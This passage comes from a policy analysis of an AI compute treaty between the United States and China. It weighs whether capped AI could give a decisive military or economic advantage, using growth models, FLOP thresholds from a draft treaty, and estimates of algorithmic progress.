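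This looks difficult on Pimpale's own numbers. A tenfold reduction would cut the $10 million interceptor to $1 million, which only matches the price of the missile. His example of a winning defence uses $100,000 interceptors, which would take a hundredfold reduction. By his breakdown, research and office costs make up roughly half to 70% of spending at two American launch companies. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and components. Pimpale gives some reasons to expect this. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

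Missile defence does have an identifiable threshold, which is the point where interceptors become cheaper than the missiles and decoys they are meant to stop. Even then, an attacker could deliver a nuclear bomb in other ways. Fearon notes that worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could approach a coast on its own. A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the target country in advance.

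### Disabling command systems

An attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate. AI would have to break into several separate, heavily protected networks and disable them all at once. This approach requires the least construction and relies on cyber operations, where AI has been improving especially quickly, so it is the most likely to become possible without warning. A training cap set above the level of existing models would also leave their cyber abilities in place.

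But an attacker would have a lot to disable, since the American command system consists of more than 150 different systems and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Even cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may contain instructions for the commander if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a response if its leaders were dead. Fearon adds that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side recovered. The attacker also could never test the plan on the real networks, because a test might look like the start of a war.

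A cyberattack therefore seems unlikely to be decisive alone. It could give the attacker some hours, which would make every other route more likely to work. Fear of a cyberattack may also do harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation would protect their ability to retaliate but raise the risk of accidental nuclear war.

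### Mass-produced autonomous weapons

AI could also help a state win through numbers. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), advises the American military to use AI in ways that exploit mass and deception. In one of its scenarios, described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones. The underlying model dates from the First World War. In its simplest form, Lanchester's square law, a force's strength rises with the square of its numbers, so a side with twice as many drones can match drones that are four times as good.

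To exploit this, AI would have to design cheap weapons and coordinate them in large numbers, and the state would need factories, materials and trained units. Fearon expects long delays between a good idea and a weapon in use, because thousands of production decisions come in between, often made by people who disagree. He suspects that the biggest military effect of AI may come from whichever state reorganises its defence industry best, and a compute treaty would barely affect that reorganisation.

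Drones can win territory that the loser doesn't consider worth a nuclear war. They helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces in the first stage of an attack on Taiwan. But even a very large number of drones doesn't make it safe to invade a nuclear power. The advantage from drones grows gradually with each additional factory, and it would become decisive only if they could also reach the other side's nuclear forces.

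### The dispute over a threshold

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". In his account, billions of automated scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robot factories would then build millions of interceptors, and tiny drones would infiltrate and sabotage the rival's nuclear forces. He thought a lead of one to three years would probably be enough, and possibly a lead of months.

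His main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. If research moved ten times faster than normal, a lead of two or three years would create a gap that large. If a cap held research to one and a half times the normal speed, a two-year lead would be worth only three years of ordinary progress. The war shows how a technological lead wins battles, but it is weak evidence on whether a lead can prevent nuclear retaliation, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

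Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two kinds of military advantage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue rivals in most conflicts while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove those deterrents. They think superintelligence could provide either one by speeding up every kind of military innovation at once. The distinction is useful for a compute treaty because, if an advantage is decisive only when it prevents nuclear retaliation, only a strategic monopoly qualifies.

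Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) takes a more gradual view. The company argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China and that this would be "enormously advantageous". It says a government could deploy new capabilities in "weeks, not years", and that its lead would spread to chips, biotechnology and materials. But Anthropic also rejects the idea that there is a point after which one side has won for good. The paper argues for export controls and doesn't examine whether such a lead would threaten any country's second-strike capability.

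Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China are competing in several areas, including the best models, computing infrastructure, global standards and the use of AI in factories and weapons, and that a lead in one doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. He thinks the most likely result is two AI powers with different strengths. This is a good reason to doubt that one number could measure the military balance. But there could still be a threshold for decisive advantage, because a state could trail in most of these areas and still be the first to find its rival's submarines.

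An advantage can be dangerous even if there is no sharp line that makes it decisive. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the size of the gap matters, and that superintelligence has no discrete threshold that would give supremacy to a country that reached it a week early. It argues that China would still expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States had superintelligence and no other country had anything similar.

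Fearon and Aschenbrenner disagree mostly about speed. Fearon's case relies on countermeasures, which take time to build. Winter-Levy compares how quickly one side turns AI into a military advantage with how quickly the other adapts. Suppose a network for tracking submarines takes eight years to build, the rival notices after two, and its countermeasures take four. The countermeasures are ready two years before the network. If AI cuts the network's building time to four years and the rival notices after one, the countermeasures arrive a year too late. If the rival's AI also halves the time it needs to build countermeasures, they are ready a year before the network.

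So in this example, a faster pace does not weaken the second strike as long as both sides speed up together. The danger is that one side moves faster than the other, which can happen when it has more compute. A low cap helps by keeping both sides slow enough for the weaker one to respond. Fearon's argument is therefore more convincing under a cap, because the cap is meant to prevent progress as rapid as Aschenbrenner's argument requires.

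Some of Fearon's other reasons hold at any speed. An attacker can't rehearse a disarming strike, so it could never be sure that its AI's estimate of success was right. Edward Geist of RAND has argued that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be computationally impossible even for a superintelligence, though Winter-Levy is reluctant to make so strong a claim.

On this evidence, there is probably a threshold for a complete disarming strike, but not for most of the capabilities it requires. Missile defence is an exception, with a threshold that depends on the cost of interceptors relative to missiles. The ability to find submarines, track mobile launchers, penetrate command networks and produce drones improves gradually, so an observer could watch each of them advance for years without knowing how close the combination was to working. A government that believes in damage limitation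 would see each improvement as a further gain, with no threshold even for the strike as a whole.

### Limits on the forces themselves

A treaty could also limit the military systems a state would need to turn an AI advantage into a decisive military one. Pimpale suggests capping satellite constellations and missile interceptors, along with the compute used for military research. A state with better AI than the treaty was meant to allow would then still have to build a large, forbidden system before it could disarm its rival.

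This barrier is strongest where the hardware is large and easy to see. Winter-Levy points out that other states would notice if someone filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence, but might not notice a sudden improvement in software that analyses existing data. Force limits would therefore restrict missile defence a lot, submarine tracking somewhat, and cyberattacks and mobile-launcher tracking very little. Radar satellites are also hard to limit because they have civilian uses.

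In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a state's economic and military secrets. Interceptors have less of this problem. For systems that do have it, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on verifiable AI chips, propose attaching a processor to each chip that could prove how the chip had been used. They list military systems among the possible applications.

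The leading state seems more likely to agree to force limits than Pimpale suggests. Pimpale argues that only the weaker state stands to gain, but a weaker state that fears losing its second-strike capability can build more warheads, delegate launch authority to lower ranks or automate the decision, all of which endanger the leader too. Force limits could also help the leader in negotiations over compute. If they make a disarming strike harder, it would take more advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage, so the compute cap could be higher. The United States might accept fewer interceptors in return for a higher compute cap, although it would give up some protection against North Korea.

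States can also protect their second strike without a treaty. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to invest in resilience and in ways to counter AI-enabled forces, whatever happens in the race for AGI. A treaty that limits forces should permit decoys, quieter submarines and separate command networks, even while it restricts interceptors. Many of these measures are low-tech, so a state with the smaller compute quota could still use them.

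## What would count as a decisive economic advantage

Decoys and quieter submarines would help a state survive a disarming strike, but they wouldn't stop a rival's economy from outgrowing its own. The argument for a low cap applies less well to an economic advantage than to a complete disarming strike, because an economic advantage builds up a little each year and there may be no level of AI capability at which it suddenly becomes decisive.

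It is also unclear what a purely economic lead would let a state do, as the case of North Korea shows. But a state that keeps growing faster can eventually afford sensors, interceptors and factories that its rival can't match, so even a rival that cares only about security has reason to care about growth.

### How growth gaps compound

Scott Alexander gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would be nine times as big after ten years. The American economy would multiply by 2.5 each year and the Chinese by 2, so the ratio between them would multiply by 1.25 each year, and 1.25^10 is about 9.3. This assumes the two economies start at the same size.

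The same sum at ordinary growth rates gives a very different answer:

| Growth per year, leader and follower | Leader's relative size after 10 years | After 20 years | Years until the leader is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150% and 100% | 9.3 | 87 | 10 |
| 10% and 5% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 49 |
| 4% and 3% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 238 |

The follower's growth rate is two-thirds of the leader's in the top row and three-quarters in the bottom row, so the relative gap is similar. The two cases differ in how much AI raises growth. If the leader grows at 4% and the follower at 3%, a government that disliked its quota would have decades to renegotiate it.

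Most economists expect something near the bottom row. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected American growth of 2.5% a year, and the experts expected around 4% if AI progressed rapidly. Cunningham (2025) lists other forecasts of the growth AI will add, ranging from 0.15% (Penn Wharton Budget Model) to 30% (Epoch AI). The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, but mostly leaves that case out of its analysis.

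Alexander's numbers are for a high cap. Plan A eventually allows millions to billions of AIs as capable as top human geniuses, and lets the supply of compute keep growing. A cap meant to keep both states below the decisive level would rule out most of that, so the bottom row is probably a better guide to a low cap than the top row. But a government that expects explosive growth even from weaker AI would not accept this, and nobody can yet prove that expectation wrong.

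### More copies under the same ceiling

Two states could have equally good AI under a treaty and still grow at different rates, because the one with the larger quota could run more copies. In their 2025 paper on verifiable chips, Aarne and Petrie write that a ceiling on measured capabilities would still let a country with more compute or more efficient algorithms gain economic and military advantages "by being able to deploy the models more widely".

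How much the extra copies matter depends on how much of the economy's work AI does. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models a world in which AI can replace people at any task, so total labour is the sum of human and AI labour. Suppose two states each have 100 human workers and the same models, but one has seven times the other's quota.

| AI workers in the smaller-quota state | AI workers in the larger-quota state | Total labour | Ratio of total labour |
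|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 101 and 107 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 70 | 110 and 170 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 700 | 200 and 800 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 1,100 and 7,100 | 6.5 |

The quota ratio is the same in every row, but it hardly affects the total while AI does little of the work. Once AI does nearly all of it, the two economies differ by almost as much as their quotas. A low cap therefore makes the ratio matter less economically, but there is no threshold at which the advantage begins, so negotiators would have to agree on how much inequality they could tolerate.

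The table probably overstates the problem for weak AI. If AI can do only some tasks, people have to do the rest, and extra copies soon run out of useful work. China also has a much larger workforce than the United States, which would offset some of the American lead in AI workers. But the table shows the difference in output at only one moment. If the state with more output can use it to get still more AI, the gap will grow.

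### Feedback that widens a lead

In normal competition, a lead shrinks as the follower copies and invests. Sytsma defines an economic advantage as decisive when feedback widens the lead faster than copying and investment can close it, until nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance. The definition does not specify a level of AI capability.

The model still has a threshold, but it is in the strength of the feedback. Say that the technology gap between two states closes on its own at a rate a, and the gap in how widely they use AI closes at a rate b. Wider use also improves the technology, with strength β, and better technology encourages wider use, with strength ρ. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close when

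ab > βρ

and grow without limit when the inequality is reversed. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, a and b are both 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The two sides come to 0.0625 and 0.005, and the follower catches up. In another, a and b are 0.2 while β and ρ are both 0.9. That gives 0.04 against 0.81, and the leader pulls away even though its AI workers are no more productive than people.

If AI speeds up AI research, a becomes negative and the technology gap reinforces itself. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over wide ranges of assumptions, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the leader's head start and how quickly investment responded. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew the self-reinforcement term evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths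 of the runs assumed that a lead in AI would widen itself.

Sytsma chose a hundredfold income gap as a convenient sign of extreme inequality, not as a threshold, and says 80 or 120 would do as well. A hundredfold gap corresponds to a growth difference of about 26 percentage points a year. At that gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

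The causes of these extreme gaps are more useful to treaty designers than their frequency. Self-reinforcing AI progress was present in 96% of them. Nearly all the others came from a slower loop, in which the leader spent its AI income on hardware, used the hardware to run more AI, and earned more income. In a shorter piece also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI and 14.5 years without it. A training cap could weaken self-reinforcing progress, although the state with more compute could still run more AI research assistants. A fixed quota would break the slower loop directly.

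With the quotas fixed, an unequal ratio produces a limited gap instead of a growing one. Suppose both states use all the compute they are allowed, in a ratio of R to 1. In Sytsma's technology equation, the gap then settles where catching up exactly offsets what the leader learns from wider use:

technology ratio = R^(β/a).

With β = 0.05 and a = 0.25, a 7 to 1 quota ratio makes the leader's technology about 1.5 times as productive as its rival's, and a 2 to 1 ratio makes it 1.15 times as productive. With β = 0.2 and a = 0.15, the figures are 13 and 2.5. Sytsma says there is no historical precedent from which to estimate β. Two governments could therefore agree on the equation and still disagree about whether the effects of a 7 to 1 ratio would be minor or catastrophic.

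### Whether a leader could outgrow the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats runaway growth as a real possibility. Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but it could with AI and robots that can do any job. Those workers would produce more output, and hence still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger, so the bigger of two isolated economies would grow faster.

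Forethought represents this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is a constant. Consider two economies of size 60 and 40 that share no trade or technology and start out growing at 3% and 2%:

| Year | Growth rate of the larger | Growth rate of the smaller | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 2.25 |
| 30 | 30% | 5% | 6 |
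| 33 | 300% | 5.9% | 51 |

The formula reaches infinity a few months later, so it can't be literally true. But it shows why a slow start may not be reassuring. For 20 years the gap grows but looks manageable to the smaller state, and 13 years later that state is economically irrelevant.

Trade makes a decisive economic advantage harder to achieve. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if everyone else traded freely, they would outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States could reach that share if AI did for it what industrialisation did for Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. The danger to China is therefore greater if a compute treaty leaves it facing an American-led bloc that restricts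 trade than if it can keep trading with everyone else.

A leading country would also struggle to make everything it needs, especially chips. Forethought considers a case in which breaking off trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with over half of world output would keep its share, and might accept the loss if growth were fast enough to reverse it quickly.

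Forethought considers copying a more serious obstacle. Discoveries often cost far less to imitate than to make, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories. Forethought thinks the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if its government made a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

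A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objected that spying and copying happen at human speed, so a country well into an explosion of AI progress could advance too quickly for rivals to keep up that way. This seems plausible for an unrestricted race. Under a low cap, the leader's research would stay much closer to human speed, and rivals would have time to copy it. A fixed quota would also interrupt Forethought's loop. The leader could still build ordinary machines and factories, but countries already do that without explosive growth.

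### The case that adoption decides

Political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that states rise more by spreading a major technology through their whole economy than by inventing it or leading the most glamorous industry (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, reviewing Ding's book). In an article for China Leadership Monitor, he attributes America's economic rise between 1870 and 1914 to its success in adapting machine tools to almost every branch of industry. America did not dominate the most important innovations in electricity or chemicals, the new sectors of the time.

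The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which separates inventing a method from building useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. A good score on a test of the model doesn't show that the product is useful. On this account, a state with seven times the compute doesn't get seven times the economic benefit, because firms still have to reorganise their work around AI.

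China's strategy also rests partly on the idea that compute isn't everything. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. Chan said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered. But Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical products. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and developers now download Chinese models from the Hugging Face platform more often than American ones.

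None of this proves China is ahead on adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys comparing adoption in the two countries contradict each other. According to the introduction to an interview published by Lawfare, Ding thinks China is much worse at spreading technology than people usually assume. If Ding is right, slower adoption would add to the effect of a smaller quota, and the growth gap could be wider than the compute ratio alone suggests.

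Faster adoption can also make up for a smaller quota, but only for a while. Suppose the quotas are 7 to 1, and the United States puts a fifth of its compute to productive use while China uses three-fifths of its own. The productive compute is then 1.4 against 0.6, or 2.3 to 1. As American firms learn to use the rest, the ratio climbs back towards 7 to 1. Smartphones, which Sytsma uses as a benchmark, took about four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption. AI may take longer, but a treaty would probably have to last longer than that too.

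Forethought describes AI that can replace workers outright, while Ding's historical cases are about tools that people had to learn to use. A low cap would keep AI closer to such tools, so Ding's argument applies better to the economics of a treaty than to those of an open race. It still doesn't settle the security question. In Senate testimony, Ding (2023) limited the argument to economic competition and said it had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

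### Economic remedies

The most direct remedy is to limit the compute that runs AI as well as the compute that trains it. Aarne and Petrie note that a cap on total data-centre compute wouldn't need special chips, only good tracking of the chip supply. In the example where each state has 100 human workers, cutting AI labour from 100 to 10 in the smaller-quota state and from 700 to 70 in the larger-quota state reduces the ratio of their total labour from 4 to 1.5. But the smaller-quota state's total labour falls by 45%, from 200 to 110, while the larger-quota state's falls by 79%, from 800 to 170. The United States would therefore give up far more than China, which would get most of the benefit.

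Sharing models is a smaller concession for the leader. In Plan A, AIs trained under the shared ceiling are available to everyone in the world. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which each state runs the shared model privately on its own protected chips, and the state that built it can't take it back. That would stop either side from keeping a better model to itself, but it wouldn't change how many copies each side could run. The United States could also rent China some of its compute, but it could then cut China off in a crisis, so China would hesitate to build its economy on that compute.

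Another possibility is for the state that gains more to pay the other. Plan A offers other countries a share of the wealth AI creates if they follow the rules, and a bilateral treaty could do something similar. In Grieco's terms, if a deal is worth 3 to one state and 5 to the other, a payment of 1 from the second to the first leaves both with 4. But growth gaps compound, so the payments would have to grow too. It is hard to imagine the American Congress approving larger payments to China every year.

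Plan A proposes to address unequal growth by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. This would work best for robot factories, which inspectors can see and count, and badly for software, finance or drug design, where an ordinary office can use AI's advice without building anything new. Inspectors would also have to decide when AI had made a factory outside the zones more productive, and nearly every firm would have some reason to deny it.

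Monitoring doesn't limit growth by itself, either. Suppose the zones start as 1% of two equal economies and grow at Alexander's rates of 150% and 100%, while everything outside them grows at 3%. The leader's economy is 1.4 times the follower's after five years and 8.4 times after ten, nearly the same as without zones. To keep the economies close, the treaty would have to cap the size of the zones or hold both sides' zones to the same growth rate. The two governments would then be negotiating directly over how rich each country may get, instead of over chips.

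Limits on military forces could reduce the danger from any remaining gap. Aarne and Petrie warn that such limits may stop being enough if the two states' technology and economic strength become too unequal. A treaty could instead require the two sides to renegotiate their quotas when one economy pulls ahead, but Sytsma's results suggest that this might come too late. Sytsma tested a package of restrictions on the leader's AI progress and hardware, imposed once its income reached five times the follower's. Among cases that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the medium-strength version prevented it in 68% without self-reinforcing AI, but only 6% with it.

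## Turning a capability level into a compute limit

Restrictions may come too late if one economy has already pulled ahead, so a compute treaty has to set its limits in advance. Two governments that agreed to keep AI below the decisive level would still need to turn that level into a number of FLOP. Researchers can predict a model's average performance fairly well from its training compute, but they are much worse at predicting its particular abilities. Any limit will also go out of date as algorithms improve.

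### What training compute predicts

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In post-training, developers adjust it further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss is better. It falls smoothly as compute grows, roughly according to

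L = E + A/F^α

where F is training compute in FLOP, E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to data. If α is 0.15, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above E, and the next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left.

A treaty is concerned with what models can do, and loss doesn't measure that directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Within a family of models that share the same algorithms and data, capability rises with the logarithm of compute:

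capability = k ln F + b

Here b is the quality of the algorithms, and k averages about 0.17 in the three families the researchers could check. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Particular abilities are harder to predict because a smooth rise in average capability can produce a sudden rise on a single test. In the same framework, a model's score on a test follows an S-curve that depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. If a test has a difficulty of 2.5 and a steep curve, models with capabilities of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 might score 2%, 50% and 98%, with each model needing about 20 times more compute than the one before. A developer who had seen only the first model would have little idea that the third would pass easily.

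To predict the jump, researchers need to know how difficult the test is, which they can't estimate accurately until some models do well on it. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the hardest tests are probably too high, so models may pass those tests sooner than predicted. OpenAI's loss records from 2022 to 2026 have the same limitation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

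Developers can also specialise. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding test than their overall capability predicts and worse on a test that involves images, while some of Google's models show the opposite pattern. A state could similarly use its permitted FLOP for cyber operations or for analysing sonar data. Two models of the same size, with the same average score, might then differ greatly in military value.

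### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a draft treaty that prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. That limit is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues expect models under the limit to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and they want a buffer in case algorithms improve.

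A lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can't stop people from using those models, but it might prevent large improvements to them.

Monitoring would start at 10^22 FLOP. Developers planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to submit their code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Sixteen H100s at full speed take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross this threshold by accident. Models of this size have seemed harmless so far, and the treaty body could watch them to learn how fast algorithms were improving despite the bans.

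Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly. They limit FLOP instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed thresholds for international agreements ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some of these would only trigger oversight, so they aren't all estimates of the same danger, but a ten-thousandfold range still suggests that the proposers had little evidence for choosing a number.

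The MIRI limits also have a different purpose from a cap below the decisive level. They are meant to prevent superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A state might be able to coerce its rival with much less capable AI. A limit that prevents superintelligence could therefore still be high enough for the ratio between quotas to matter.

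### How better algorithms use up the margin

A fixed limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose that each year developers need only 1/g as much compute to reach the same capability. A cap of Q FLOP is then worth Q × g^t in today's terms after t years. If the cap starts a factor of M below the decisive level, this safety margin runs out when g^t = M, which gives

t = ln M / ln g.

The margin shrinks by a factor of g each year, so a margin of 100 lasts 4.2 years at g = 3 and 2 years at g = 10. Doubling the margin to 200 adds only about seven and a half months at g = 3.

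Nobody knows what margin the MIRI limit provides, but larger models could provide a lower bound. The run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example is 350 times the limit. If a model of that size, trained with present algorithms, would not give a state a decisive advantage, the margin is at least 350. That margin would last at least 5.3 years at g = 3 and 3.3 years at g = 6. But the larger model would also have to confer no decisive advantage when a state ran as many copies of it as the treaty allowed, which is harder to check.

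Scher and colleagues based their limit on the algorithms of mid-2025, so some of the margin has already gone. To hold capability at the same level in December 2026, the limit would have to fall to about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP if g has been 3, and to about 9 × 10^22 if it has been 6.

Erosion also weakens verification. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would need five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a secret run on them hardly seems worthwhile. After three years at g = 3, developers would need only a twenty-seventh as much compute to train an equally capable model, and the 16 chips could do it in about 68 days.

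### What the ratio does

The same arithmetic shows how unequal quotas give the larger state a head start. The calculation below is original, not a published estimate. It assumes that the larger state has a quota of 8, the smaller state has a quota of 1, and the decisive level is 100, all in today's effective compute. It also assumes that both states have equally good algorithms, which improve at the same rate, and that each state uses its whole quota on one training run.

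The larger state starts a factor of 12.5 below the decisive level and the smaller state a factor of 100 below it. At g = 3, the larger state reaches the level after 2.3 years and the smaller state after 4.2, so the larger state has a lead time of 1.9 years. If D is the decisive level and R is the ratio between the quotas, the lead time is

ln(D/1)/ln g − ln(D/R)/ln g = ln R / ln g.

The lead time does not depend on the decisive level. If that level were 10,000 instead of 100, the two states would reach it after 6.5 and 8.4 years, still 1.9 years apart.

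| Yearly efficiency factor g | Years until the larger state reaches the level | Years until the smaller state does | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.2 | 11.4 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

This weakens the case for a low cap. If the treaty cuts both quotas to a tenth, each state takes 2.1 years longer to reach the decisive level at g = 3, but the larger state's lead stays the same. A low cap therefore postpones the ratio's effect, and reduces it only if the treaty ends or tightens its limits before the larger state reaches the decisive level. A smaller ratio does shorten the lead, from 1.8 years at 7 to 1 to about seven and a half months at 2 to 1, again with g = 3.

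The result also depends heavily on the assumption that each state puts its whole quota into one run. If the treaty adds a training cap of 1 for both states, they reach the decisive level together after 4.2 years, even though one still has eight times as much compute as the other. This is a strong reason to have a common training cap as well as quotas, at least while both states obey it.

The assumption that both states have equal algorithms matters just as much. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If the smaller state made a discovery of that size and kept it secret, the discovery would nearly cancel an 8 to 1 quota ratio. If the larger state did so, the effective ratio would be 58 to 1, and the lead time at g = 3 would be 3.7 years.

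Algorithms may also improve faster in the larger state, because more compute allows more experiments. If g were 4 in the larger state and 3 in the smaller one, the larger state would reach a level of 100 after 1.8 years, 2.4 years before the smaller state. At a level of 1,000, its lead would be 2.8 years. Unless both states' algorithms improve equally fast, the lead depends on where the decisive level is. A compute treaty can't easily ensure that they do.

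### How fast algorithms improve

Scher and colleagues use g = 3, based on the historical trend. Newer estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. Ho and colleagues find that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year among the most capable models, with a range from 1 to 50. They find a fall of about ninefold a year among the models with the most efficient algorithms at each date, with a range from 3 to 40. Much of the uncertainty comes from k, which they could estimate only from Meta's LLaMA models. A margin of 100 would last 14 months if g were 50 and would never shrink if g were 1.

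A compute cap might itself slow algorithmic progress. One historical estimate is that pretraining efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested important innovations from that period on small models and used other studies' estimates for those it hadn't tested. At that scale, it could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

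Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help more as compute grows. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. The second was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes made up 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

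If future innovations follow this pattern, developers under a fixed cap would gain less from them, and g could be well below 3, which would help a treaty. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than models trained with about 10^24 FLOP, and the larger gains are extrapolations. The same finding suggests that a state with more compute benefits more from each discovery, so the assumption of equal algorithms is doubtful when quotas are unequal.

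The newest data suggest faster progress. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain analysed this record for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

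Multiplying g by seven would be wrong for two reasons. Loss also falls when a company uses more chips, so the slope reflects both physical compute and better algorithms. And if loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a slope seven times as steep means raising the yearly growth factor to the seventh power. A company whose effective compute had been doubling every year would now be increasing it 128-fold. That growth would exhaust a margin of 100 within a year. A treaty that froze physical compute would remove the part of the growth that comes from adding chips, but the loss data alone don't show how large that part is.

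The acceleration may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, progress was slower than its normal rate before 2026 and has been faster than normal since. A temporary acceleration seems at least as plausible as a permanent one, since the fast period covers only a few months of models from one company.

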